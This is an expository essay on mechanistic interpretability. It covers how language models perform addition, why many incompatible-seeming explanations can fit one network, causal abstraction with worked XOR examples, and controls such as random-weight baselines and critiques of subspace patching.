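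GPT-J's mistakes fit the circular account fairly well. It got 80.5% of the sums right, and 74% of its wrong numerical answers were exactly ten too low or ten too high. Kantamneni and Tegmark first suspected that the model was failing to carry, but answers that were ten too low were not especially common when the last digits added up to ten or more, as they should have been if that were the cause. Instead, the model's scores for possible answers rose and fell with a period of ten, so numbers ten away from the right answer also scored highly. However, the researchers found this explanation only after looking at the errors.

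Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found something different again when they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They trained a second network to imitate the model's MLPs using 30 million features, few of which are active at once, and mapped how the active features influence one another.

Researchers found that Claude adds 36 and 59 using two parallel paths. One path approximates the sum, with features for numbers near 36 and near 60 leading to a feature for sums near 92. The other finds the last digit exactly, using a feature that works like an entry in an addition table: numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Together the two paths give 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one, which was not the method they had found inside it.

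The feature for 6 + 9 was also active in different kinds of text, including tables of astronomical measurements. In one academic citation, the model had to predict the publication year from the journal's volume number, 36, and what it had learned about when the journal began. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This is strong evidence that the feature has a stable function, because the citation is so different from the original prompt.

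The study doesn't show how much of Claude's arithmetic works this way. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose their examples from the successes. Their maps also describe an imitation of Claude that doesn't match it perfectly, so they checked their main findings by intervening on Claude itself.

### Whether the findings conflict

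These accounts overlap more than they first appear to. For example, a neuron's input might be cos(2π(*a* + *b* − 5)/10), which is 1 when the sum ends in 5, about 0.81 when it ends in 4 or 6, and −1 when it ends in 0. If the neuron responds only to high values, one could call it either a heuristic for sums that end in 5 or a readout of the circle with period 10. It would also act much like the feature in Claude for sums ending in 5. Similarly, a neuron that serves as a readout of the circle with period 100 would respond to a range of numbers.

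This can't explain every difference. Nikankin and colleagues found a neuron in Llama3-8B that responds to subtractions with results divisible by 8, but the helix has no circle with that period. They argue that such wave-like features are only part of a more complex mechanism.

The two studies also disagree about how the neurons work together. Nikankin and colleagues describe many independent contributions to the answer, in no particular order, whereas Kantamneni and Tegmark describe a model that first represents the sum and then reads the answer from it. For GPT-J the evidence favours a sequence, because patching in the helix for the sum at the last token restored much of the right answer's score. But many neurons, each with a narrow role, could still be building and reading this helix.

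Some of the disagreement may come from what each study examined. Kantamneni and Tegmark worked mainly on GPT-J, and their evidence was weakest for the Llama model. Nikankin and colleagues worked mainly on Llama3-8B, and removing heuristics had less effect in GPT-J and Pythia than in Llama3-70B. The studies also used different prompts. GPT-J answered 80.5% of sums correctly with numbers below 100 and an instruction in the prompt, but only 23% with numbers up to 300 and no instruction.

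Both accounts are short in outline but long when described in full. Kantamneni and Tegmark can summarise their procedure in four steps. But when they modelled the inputs to GPT-J's 4,587 most important neurons, their formula had 27 adjustable numbers for each neuron, or about 124,000, far more than the 10,000 answers in a complete table of the sums. Even then, the fitted neurons performed only about 75% as well as the real ones. For addition in Llama3-8B, Nikankin and colleagues' account requires a label and a strength for each of 3,200 neurons. That is shorter than a table of the 90,601 sums in their range but much longer than a rule for addition. These figures are only upper limits, since someone may find shorter descriptions.

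### Networks with the same output and different internal order

A network may perform a task perfectly without finding a short solution, even when one exists. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) proposes that ordinary training tends to produce a "fractured entangled representation". A representation is fractured if the network handles one concept with several separate pieces that it uses in different contexts. It is entangled if things that should be independent affect each other. In a network that draws pictures, for instance, the neurons that change a person's hair colour might also change the leaves in the background. The paper compares such a network to software full of copied code and special cases.

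Kumar and colleagues' evidence comes from small networks that each draw a single picture. A network takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour, so researchers can plot any neuron's response at every position as a picture and see how the final image comes together. One network, which drew a skull, came from Picbreeder, an experiment that evolved networks through an open-ended search instead of training them towards a fixed target. The team then trained another network to draw the same skull, using gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps to reduce error.

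The two networks drew the same picture of a skull, but the evolved network was far more orderly inside. The researchers also varied individual weights, which worked much better for changing meaningful aspects of the picture in networks like the evolved one. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes such networks as equivalent under observation but different under intervention. A description of the skull would be equally long for both networks, but a description of what each weight does would probably be longer for the disorderly one.

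It is hard to tell how far this result applies to large models. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that they studied a toy problem, and they don't claim that all gradient descent has this effect. Their target picture specified the right colour for every possible input, so the trained network never had to handle a new case, where a general rule would have helped. An orderly solution was also certain to exist, because an orderly network had drawn the skull, but many things that language models learn may have no such solution. The modular addition network is a counterexample to any strong version of the hypothesis, because gradient descent towards a fixed target did produce a unified procedure there.

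Language models show some signs of both order and fracture. Claude uses the same 6 + 9 feature in sums, tables and citations, which is the kind of reuse Kumar and colleagues would expect from an orderly network. But GPT-J seems to represent three-digit numbers differently from smaller ones, although the same rules of addition apply to both. In Llama3-8B, roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation are unique to that operation, but this is weaker evidence of fracture because different operations need some different steps.

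### Whether a long list of heuristics is a mechanism

A large collection of heuristics can be a determinate mechanism. A neuron in Llama3-8B responds to certain prompts and raises the scores of certain outputs regardless of who studies it, and removing it has measurable effects. Similarly, a country's tax rules may fill thousands of pages with exceptions and still determine how much each person owes. If language models add with heuristics, this supports Lillicrap and Kording's view that descriptions of capable networks will be long, but there could still be a fact about how the models add.

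How the mechanism is divided into heuristics depends more on the researcher. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their categories by looking for patterns that people can recognise. Their program also tested only certain ranges, so it would label a neuron that responds to numbers from 105 to 205 as a detector for 100 to 200. A researcher who started by describing the responses as waves would produce a different list for the same neurons.

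The length of a description also affects how useful it is for new inputs. A heuristic for the last digit works for numbers of any size, but a heuristic for results between 150 and 180 doesn't help with a sum near 5,000. Llama3-8B has both kinds, so the list of heuristics would probably grow as researchers included larger numbers, though more slowly than the number of possible sums. If it grew almost as fast, the model would be little different from a lookup table. The arithmetic studies used fixed ranges of numbers, so they don't show how fast the list grows.

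A model might also replace its heuristics with a procedure later in training, as the modular addition network replaced its memorised answers. Nikankin and colleagues found no sign of such a change in Pythia-6.9B between training steps 23,000 and 143,000. The model gradually acquired its final heuristics, and at every stage its accuracy fell almost to zero when they removed the 25 neurons in each layer that best matched a prompt. All the language models in these studies date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may add differently.

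Researchers who want to predict less may find shorter descriptions. Simon and colleagues expect simple mathematical laws to describe overall properties of networks, such as how well they perform after training. They compare the search for these laws to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology. Such a law might predict how often a model gets sums wrong, but not how it adds 36 and 59 to get 95.

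## Whether one behaviour has one correct explanation

A neuron that helps a language model add can be described as a heuristic for sums that end in 5 or as a readout of a circle with period 10, and these descriptions are nearly equivalent. But two descriptions could also pass every test researchers set and still differ on the steps the network carries out. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in networks small enough to check every candidate explanation, and found tens of thousands of explanations for a single network.

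### Identifiability

Statisticians call a model identifiable if different values of its parameters always predict different data. Suppose two people stand on a scale together and it shows 140 kg. A model with one parameter for each person's weight is not identifiable from this reading, because 60 kg and 80 kg predict it as well as 70 kg and 70 kg do. Repeating the measurement doesn't help. Finding each person's weight requires a different measurement, such as weighing one person alone, or an extra assumption, such as that both weigh the same.

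Méloux and colleagues apply this idea to explanations of networks. They define an explanation as an algorithm together with a mapping, which matches each step of the algorithm to a place in the network and each of its values to the activations that represent it. The explanation of a behaviour is identifiable if only one combination of algorithm and mapping meets the criteria for a valid explanation.

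Philosophers of science call a similar problem the underdetermination of theory by evidence, which occurs when the evidence fits more than one theory. New evidence can sometimes show which theory is right, but in some cases no possible evidence could. For example, Newton believed in absolute space, but his laws predict the same observations whether the solar system is at rest in it or moving through it at a constant velocity.

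Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that researchers can measure and change every variable in a neural network exactly, which nobody can do with the weather or an economy. So if several explanations of a network's behaviour still remain, missing data can't be the reason.

### Causal abstraction and a worked example

Causal abstraction is a formal relation between a detailed system and a simpler description of it. An algorithm *A* is a causal abstraction of a network *N* if interventions on the two have matching effects. Geiger and colleagues express this with two translations: τ turns states of the network into states of the algorithm, and ω turns interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. For every intervention *I* that ω covers,

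τ(state of *N* after *I*) = state of *A* after ω(*I*).

Changing the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the change and making it in the algorithm.

The blog post *Paper Spotlight* (2025) describes a network that makes this concrete. It computes XOR, a function that gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and otherwise 0. Three hidden neurons, *h*₁, *h*₂ and *h*₃, sit between the inputs and the output. The output neuron gives 1 when *h*₁ + *h*₂ − 2*h*₃ is more than ½. (The activations are very close to 0 or 1, and the table rounds them.)

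| Inputs that are 1 | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | *h*₃ | *h*₁ + *h*₂ − 2*h*₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither: (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second only: (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| First only: (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both: (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the post, two imaginary students explain this network. Alice defines *a*₁ = *h*₁ − *h*₃, which is 1 only when the first input alone is on, and *a*₂ = *h*₂ − *h*₃, which is 1 only when the second input alone is on. The output is then *a*₁ OR *a*₂. Bob defines *b*₁ = 1 − *h*₃, which is 1 unless both inputs are on, and *b*₂ = *h*₁ + *h*₂ − *h*₃, which is 1 if at least one input is on. In his explanation, the output is *b*₁ AND *b*₂.

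An interchange intervention can test either account. The researcher runs the network on a base input but gives one variable the value it has on another input, the source, then makes the same swap in the algorithm and compares the outputs. If the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 0), Alice's *a*₁ is 0 on the base and 1 on the source, while *a*₂ is 1 on the base. After the swap both are 1, so her algorithm gives 1 OR 1 = 1. In the network, the swap raises *h*₁ to 1 and leaves *h*₂ at 1 and *h*₃ at 0. The weighted sum is 2, so the network also gives 1. No ordinary input puts the hidden neurons in this state, so the swap tests a case that isn't in the table.

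*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) defines interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) as the share of such swaps after which the algorithm and the network agree. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), an IIA of 100% means that the algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network, and a lower IIA measures how well the algorithm approximates it.

A wrong mapping lowers the IIA. Suppose Alice had claimed that *h*₁ alone carries *a*₁. With (0, 0) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, *a*₁ is 0 for both inputs, so her algorithm still gives 0. But copying *h*₁ from the source sets it to 1, and the network gives 1. The algorithm and the network agree on 13 of the 16 pairs of base and source, for an IIA of 81%.

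With their actual mappings, both students score 100% on every swap of their own variables, because *b*₁ + *b*₂ always equals *a*₁ + *a*₂ + 1 and the output neuron depends only on this sum. Yet Alice calls the output neuron an OR gate and Bob calls it an AND gate.

### Counting every explanation

Méloux and colleagues trained their networks instead of choosing the weights by hand, and searched for explanations in the two ways interpretability researchers commonly use.

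One way to explain a network is to find a circuit first and then work out its algorithm. The researchers searched the possible circuits in a network trained on XOR and found 85 that reproduced its behaviour without error. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit as logic gates. An interpretation sets a boundary for each neuron, so that activations on one side count as 0 and those on the other as 1, and assigns the neuron a gate that turns its inputs into its output. An interpretation was consistent if the gates gave the right values throughout the circuit on every input. The circuits averaged 535.8 consistent interpretations, which makes about 45,500 explanations of one network.

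The other way starts with an algorithm and looks for it in the network. The researchers took just two algorithms for XOR, tried the possible mappings of their intermediate steps onto parts of the network, and measured the IIA of each. They found 159 mappings with perfect IIA.

Many of these explanations are incompatible, at least if each is taken as the only account of what the network does. They assign the same step to different neurons, or different steps to the same neurons. For example, one explanation has the network first check whether either input is on, while another has it first check for each input alone, so they describe different intermediate results.

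Larger networks had many more explanations. Across the sizes that Méloux and colleagues tried, the median count rose from 38 to 910,000 on one measure and from 8 to 3,700 on another. Training a network on several tasks lowered the counts but still left more than one explanation. They also found 3,209 circuits in part of a network that classified handwritten digits, so the result doesn't depend on XOR. In their conference poster, they add that multiple explanations remained even with longer training and noise.

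### From many explanations to no fact of the matter

Some readers might conclude that there is no fact about which algorithm a network uses. *Paper Spotlight* comes close to this when it calls the existence of a true mechanism "subjective". The counts alone don't establish it. The full argument needs something like these premises:

1. An explanation is correct if it meets the criteria that interpretability researchers use.
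2. Many explanations of the same behaviour in the same network meet them.
3. Some of these are incompatible, so they can't all describe the network's mechanism.
4. Nothing else about the network favours one of them over the others.
5. Large networks are like the small ones in these respects.

Méloux and colleagues have shown that many explanations meet the criteria in the networks they studied. Their experiments provide much less direct evidence about the other premises.

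### Whether the criteria are too weak

Matching a network's outputs is a lenient test of a circuit. Either copy in Wang and colleagues' toy network would pass it, and including an unneeded connection doesn't lower a circuit's score. Passing this test alone is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is correct.

Even an intervention can be a weak test of an explanation. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, questions about capital cities with two possible answers. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the right answer's lead over the wrong one by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The same neurons mattered for new questions too. But replacing their activations with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because the activations were nearly the same for every question.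 The model depends on the neurons' usual level of activity, and Yavuz found no evidence that they carry anything about a particular city. The zeroing results alone would also fit neurons that carry what the model has learned about capitals.

Better tests can therefore eliminate plausible explanations, but they don't always leave just one. Alice and Bob both pass every interchange intervention on their variables. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, treat this kind of alignment as necessary but not sufficient for a correct interpretation. That is a good reason to doubt that passing the current tests makes an explanation correct. It also means that critics of the enumeration study still have to say what else a correct explanation needs.

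### Small networks and large ones

XOR has only four possible inputs, so different algorithms can easily agree on all of them. A language model handles an enormous variety of text, so a false explanation of it has many more chances to fail. Networks that learned several tasks had fewer explanations, which suggests that extra demands narrow the choice. But large models also have far more parts in which to locate an algorithm, and the number of explanations rose steeply with network size when the task stayed the same.

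The interpretability company Goodfire showed that removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz then asked how many neurons such a change requires, and whether removing other neurons would also work. Nobody can list every explanation of a language model, but Yavuz listed every subset of a small group of neurons.

Each question took two steps to answer, such as going from the Eiffel Tower to France and then from France to its capital. For each one, Yavuz picked 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question about the first step alone. This often made the model prefer the intermediate answer, "France", to "Paris". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. Across three models with between 1 and 2 billion weights, replacing all 12 activations changed the preferred answer in 28 cases. In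 17 of those cases, two subsets with no neurons in common were each enough to change it.

Such pairs were common when the model only slightly preferred the right answer (13 of 15 cases) and less common when the preference was large (4 of 13). Yavuz chose the cutoff between small and large preferences after seeing some of the results, so this pattern needs confirmation. Some of the alternatives may exist simply because a slight preference is easy to overturn. Several small changes can each reverse it without each being a rival account of how the model normally reaches that answer.

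### How many of the explanations are really different

Some of the 45,500 explanations are trivial variants of each other. Méloux and colleagues list 24 readings of one circuit, but these use only six ways of dividing the activations into 0s and 1s. Readings that share a division differ only in what a gate would do with inputs it never receives.

In the hand-built network, for example, Alice's *a*₁ and *a*₂ are never both 1 on an ordinary input, so describing the output neuron as an XOR gate instead of an OR gate fits all four inputs. An interchange intervention can set both to 1, as it did above, and the network then outputs 1, which matches OR but not XOR. OR is therefore the correct reading of the two, although the ordinary inputs don't reveal this. We can't infer from the single listed circuit what share of all the readings such interventions would rule out.

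To count explanations, researchers need a rule for when two are the same. Sun and Toneva propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They used this idea to develop a similarity measure that compares the representations of networks implementing each interpretation. They tried it on six algorithms that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, four that sort the list and two that count the numbers. Similarity averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms but only 0.01 between a sorting and a counting algorithm. Two explanations can thus differ in detail but have a similar general approach.

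Alice's and Bob's algorithms are different by Sun and Toneva's rule. A second network with only two hidden neurons, one for "at least one input is on" and one for "not both are on", carries out Bob's algorithm. Its hidden neurons have the same activations for (0, 1) as for (1, 0), so no mapping onto them could recover Alice's variables, which have different values for these two inputs.

In language models, circuits that look different may do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. The models had to repeat a sequence of words they had already seen, and the researchers varied how common the words were. The circuits contained different connections, even when the researchers repeated the search with words of similar frequency. But in every model except the smallest,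 the connections found in most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers conclude that the search method picks from a set of interchangeable circuits.

They also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed by ablation that six of these used different components for the two rules. The circuits for the two rules differed in function as well as structure. This makes the result for Pythia more convincing, though it covers only simple tasks and could miss differences finer than connections between whole components. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), which also starts from the findings of Méloux and colleagues, reports that its alternative circuits are not functionally interchangeable, so researchers can't assume that alternatives are equivalent without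 testing them.

### Whether sparsity or stricter tests would select a winner

One way to choose between explanations is to prefer the one with the fewest parts. This rules out circuits with idle connections, but several explanations can tie for the fewest. For the question about *The Lion King*, Yavuz found at least four different sets of four neurons that were each enough to change Qwen3-1.7B's answer. The same two neurons appeared in every set.

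Simplicity also depends on what counts as a single unit, and nothing about the network makes one way of counting correct. Bob's algorithm uses three gates: OR, NAND (which gives 1 unless both its inputs are 1) and AND. Alice's uses five if each check that one input is 1 and the other is 0 requires a NOT gate and an AND gate, but three if each check counts as one gate.

A stricter rule could require each variable in the algorithm to correspond to a single neuron. Alice's description would fail because each of her variables combines two neurons, and Bob's would fail on one of his variables. The rule would favour a third description, the one closest to the weights, in which the network adds the two inputs and subtracts 2 if both are on. That seems a reasonable choice for this network, but the rule would be a poor one for language models, where features often correspond to directions rather than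 single neurons. Researchers can allow more complicated mappings, but with no limits on the mapping, even a random network can appear to carry out almost any algorithm.

Méloux and colleagues suggest imposing stronger causal constraints or requiring an explanation to pass several kinds of test at once. Either would probably leave fewer candidate explanations. But if two algorithms are both exact abstractions of a network, more interventions of the kind they already cover can't distinguish them, so choosing between them requires a preference about what an explanation should be like.

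### Doing without a unique explanation

Méloux and colleagues also suggest that people may not need a unique explanation. An engineer who wants to predict or control a network's behaviour can use any explanation that supports the right predictions and interventions. Non-uniqueness becomes a problem if people expect interpretability to give them understanding, because they usually take understanding to mean knowing how the network really works.

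They compare the situation to classical mechanics, which physicists can formulate in two ways. The Lagrangian formulation describes a system by its positions and velocities, and the Hamiltonian formulation uses positions and momenta. Both predict the same motion, and physicists choose whichever makes a problem easier. Few people would conclude from the existence of two formulations that a pendulum has no determinate motion.

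The comparison suits some of the alternatives better than others. For ordinary systems, physicists can translate either formulation into the other without losing anything. Geiger and colleagues have a similar notion, a bijective translation, for two causal models that describe the same set-up in equal detail. Alice's and Bob's variables don't translate into each other, because only Bob's distinguish (0, 0) from (1, 1) and only Alice's distinguish (0, 1) from (1, 0). Each account is exact but leaves out something the other includes.

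### Failure to identify a mechanism and absence of one

The two people on the scale each have a definite weight, although their combined weight doesn't reveal it. A network can likewise have a determinate mechanism that a given set of tests fails to identify. For example, some tests left open whether the output neuron in the XOR network acts as OR or as XOR on Alice's variables, and a single swap was enough to determine which.

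The choice between Alice's explanation and Bob's is different, because every weight and activation in that network is already known and no further experiment could favour either one. The network still has a mechanism. Its hidden layer carries both Alice's variables and Bob's, and its output neuron compares a weighted sum with a threshold, which amounts to OR on her variables and AND on his. Both descriptions are true, just as 12 is both 3 × 4 and 2 × 6, and they conflict only if the neuron must be one gate or the other. The premise that the explanations are incompatible is therefore false for this pair.

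The number of such alternatives depends on the network. The three-neuron network has a different hidden state for each of the four inputs, which is more information than XOR requires, so it supports both accounts. Alice's account is false of the two-neuron network, even though the two networks produce the same outputs.

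## Whether any algorithm can be read into any network

Alice's and Bob's explanations of the XOR network used different variables, but each variable was a simple combination of neurons. If an explanation may use any mapping between an algorithm and a network, many more explanations pass the same tests. Philosophers ran into this problem long before machine learning researchers did, when they asked what it takes for a physical object to carry out a computation.

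### Putnam's argument and Chalmers's reply

In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary object implements every finite automaton, an abstract machine with a limited number of states and rules for moving between them. Take an automaton that alternates between states A and B, and a rock that the sun warms from 20°C to 21, 22 and then 23. If A means "20 or 22 degrees" and B means "21 or 23 degrees", the rock goes through A, B, A and B. Since the rock is never in the same physical state twice, someone could write definitions like these for any automaton. Saying that an object carries out a particular computation would then not distinguish it from any other object.

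This argument covers automata that run without input. For automata with inputs and outputs, Putnam concluded only that any object that gives the right outputs implements every automaton that would give them. Even this weaker conclusion is a problem for anyone who wants to know which of several algorithms produces a network's answers.

David Chalmers replied in 1996 that an automaton's rules also cover states it never enters. If state C would always lead to A, the rock must have a condition that corresponds to C and would always lead to the condition corresponding to A. A list of one morning's temperatures doesn't provide such a condition. Chalmers saw that this requirement was still too weak, because an object containing a clock and a dial could meet it for any automaton without inputs. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) summarises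 his solution, which was to describe computations using automata whose states have several components. Each component must correspond to a part of the object, and the parts must affect one another as the components do.

Interchange interventions test for this kind of causal match. Putnam's rock would fail the test, but a neural network may pass if the researcher can choose a complicated enough mapping.

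### Kripke's puzzle about addition

In 1982 Saul Kripke imagined a person who has never added numbers as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise, so she should have answered 5. All her past answers fit both meanings, and Kripke argued that nothing in her mind settles which one she meant. He also argued that facts about how she would answer new questions don't settle this, because nobody can answer sums of unlimited size and people would get some of them wrong.

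Part of this puzzle disappears for a trained network, because the weights fix its scores for every input it can accept, including those nobody has tried. To find out whether it adds or "quadds", one can run it on 68 + 57. But the weights don't settle which answers are mistakes. GPT-J got about a fifth of its sums wrong, and one could say either that it adds with errors or that it perfectly computes a function that differs from addition on exactly those sums. The outputs also don't determine which steps produced them.

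Geiger and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a network follows an algorithm except that it treats one pair of different objects as the same. An algorithm that included this exception would match the network perfectly. They suggest that the simpler algorithm might still explain more, perhaps because it predicts new cases better. It might also explain more if the network belongs to a larger system that corrects the exception as an error. Whether the exception counts as a mistake would then depend on facts outside the weights.

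### A theorem about unrestricted mappings

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a result for neural networks that resembles Putnam's. It concerns alignment maps, which redescribe a layer's activations as an equal number of new variables in a way that can be reversed. The researcher assigns some of the new variables to steps of the algorithm. To intervene, the researcher translates the activations *h* with the map φ, replaces one of the new variables with its value on another input, and translates back:

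*h*′ = φ⁻¹(φ(*h*) with one variable replaced).

If φ leaves the neurons as they are, each step of the algorithm must have its own group of neurons. If φ is linear, as in most studies, a step can correspond to directions that combine many neurons. Sutter and colleagues asked what happens when φ can be any reversible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of any network, in the sense that interchange interventions test, provided that:

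- someone could in principle number all the possible inputs, as with finite pieces of text;
- no two inputs produce the same activations in any layer;
- in every layer, some setting of the activations would produce each possible output;
- the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order;
- the network performs the task correctly.

These conditions are fairly mild. The researchers show that transformers with random weights almost certainly keep all inputs distinct, if one ignores rounding. Some language models may in theory be unable to produce certain outputs, but in practice they seem able to produce every output.

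A small example shows why the result is plausible. Suppose an XOR network gives each of its four inputs a separate pattern of activations. Patterns 1 to 4 stand for (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the network outputs 1 for patterns 2 and 3. Bob's algorithm checks whether at least one input is on and whether they are not both on. The map can be a lookup table that gives both answers for each pattern. Now suppose a researcher runs the input (1, 1) but replaces Bob's "at least one" variable with its value for (0, 0). Both of his variables are then 0, and his algorithm outputs 0. No ordinary input produces this combination, so the map can assign it to an unused pattern that makes the network output 0. A different table would do the same for Alice's algorithm.

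The lookup works because every input has its own pattern, and the swaps produce the required output because the map can always select a pattern that gives it. The map carries out most of the algorithm, and the network supplies little more than a code for each input. The argument fails when a network gives different inputs the same pattern, which is why Alice's account was false of the XOR network with only two hidden neurons.

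### Aligning an algorithm with random weights

A proof that a map exists doesn't show that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained reversible neural networks as maps and tested them on indirect object identification. Their algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the two names came in the same order in both halves of the sentence ("A and B … A gave to") or were reversed ("A and B … B gave to"). They looked for this algorithm in Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights.

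With an eight-layer map, the algorithm reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100% on untrained models of every size, with random weights. These models could not do the task, so the result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network gives the right answers. This is possible because training adjusts the map until the patched activations lead to the right name, so the map itself can in effect learn the task.

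The largest model began to do the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the eight-layer map gave nearly perfect results before and after that point. Those results therefore can't show whether the model has learned the algorithm. The IIA of a linear map rose roughly in line with the model's performance and approached 100% only at the end of training.

In practice, the maps were more limited than the theorem suggests. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, its IIA was low. In another experiment, a small network classified whether two pairs of objects had the same relation, with both pairs matching or both differing. Flexible maps aligned a sensible algorithm with every layer of this network, and reached more than 80% IIA even when the network's weights were random. But an algorithm that first copies the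 whole of the first object stayed at about 50% with every map they tried. The activations seemed to contain the necessary information, so the researchers suspect their maps weren't powerful enough.

### Random networks as a control

Other interpretability methods also produce explanations of random networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, by Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), is named after a 2009 study in which Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time linked several places in the salmon's brain to the emotions in the photographs. It tested each of the thousands of small volumes in the scan separately, and the researchers deliberately left out the usual correction for running so many tests. If each of 10,000 tests has a one in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, about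 ten will give one.

Méloux and colleagues did something similar with BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They randomized its weights, ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews, and averaged the activations over each sentence. Several of the main directions of variation in these averages correlated significantly with whether the review was positive. A simple probe also predicted whether the review was positive better than chance on sentences not used to train it.

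The two findings probably have different causes. Testing many directions will produce some correlations by luck, as it did with the salmon. But success on new sentences suggests that the activations do contain information about the reviews. Random weights preserve some information about the input words, so a probe can still detect words like "great" and "awful". Its success is therefore not evidence that the network learned to represent sentiment.

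*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applies the same control to sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features. Sparse autoencoders trained on transformers with random weights produced features that looked interpretable, and automated interpretability scores did not distinguish these transformers from trained ones. A good score is therefore poor evidence that training put the features there, though the features of trained networks may still be real.

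Méloux and colleagues propose treating an explanation as a statistical hypothesis. Researchers would apply the same method to the trained network and to copies of it with random weights, which serve as the null model, and accept a finding only if the trained network's result clearly differs from those of the copies. For example, a probe that reads off sentiment with 75% accuracy in a trained network would mean little if it usually scored between 70% and 76% in random copies. When they tried such a test on probing, it removed some false discoveries and made many of the remaining effects much smaller.

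They call this "a very low bar", since an explanation can beat a random network and still be wrong. Their fuller proposal asks researchers to state three things in advance: which questions about the network an explanation should answer, what form it may take, and how to measure its errors. The overall error of an explanation *e* is then

*L*(*e*) = average over questions *q* of *D*(network's true answer to *q*, answer that *e* gives to *q*),

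where *D* measures how far apart the two answers are. The best explanation is the one with the lowest *L*. Méloux and colleagues hold that no single explanation of a network is correct for every purpose, but that once researchers have made these three choices, the network determines which explanations do best. Several may still tie, and researchers should then report that uncertainty instead of picking one.

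### Whether patching can create a pathway

Linear maps can also mislead, according to Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. They studied subspace patching, which replaces only the part of an activation that lies along a chosen direction. If *v* is a direction of length 1, and *p* and *p*′ are how far the original and source activations extend along it, the patched activation is

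*h* + (*p*′ − *p*)*v*.

Makelov and colleagues' toy network copies a number *x* to its output. Its three hidden units have the values *x*, 0 and *x*, and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The third unit carries the number. The first has no effect on the output, and the second could affect it but is always 0. Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 and patches in the value from a run on 5, along the direction that weights the first two units equally. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch works as if this direction carried the number. In Makelov and colleagues' view, it instead uses variation in the disconnected first unit to activate the dormant second one.

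They found a similar effect in GPT-2 small. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a linear map, to find a direction for the position of the repeated name in an MLP layer that Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little to the task. Patching along this direction cut the right name's lead over the wrong one by 46.7% on average. Yet replacing all of the layer's activations increased the lead by 8%. At least three quarters of the dimensions in this layer have no effect on its output. When the researchers removed the part of the direction in those dimensions, the effect of patching fell to 13.5%.

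They also found a direction in the running total to which each layer adds its output, and it passed their checks. Patching along it made the model prefer the wrong name 74.8% of the time, and most of the effect remained after they removed the disconnected part.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". They regard these effects as facts about how networks arrange information, and argue that the test for illusions would reject even the toy network's third unit. With the disconnected part of that direction removed, patching from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, which leaves only 20% of the original effect.

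This figure depends on leaving the remaining part of the direction shorter than length 1. If one rescales it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues' formula requires, the third unit and the suspect direction both keep their full effect, because the output depends on only one combination of the hidden units and both remainders point along it. Without rescaling, the suspect direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than the third unit keeps. Either way, the test doesn't single out the third unit in the toy network, so Wu and colleagues' criticism holds there. Objecting that the patch produces a state that no input would doesn't help, because patching the third unit alone also produces such a state, (1, 0, 5).

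Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction in their toy example is artificial, because describing the hidden layer with different axes could make the suspect direction serve as the third unit. They argue that this is much less natural in a real transformer, where the new axes would have to mix numbers from different components, such as an MLP layer and the residual stream it adds to. Their argument therefore depends on treating those components as real parts of the network, which seems reasonable since the architecture computes them separately.

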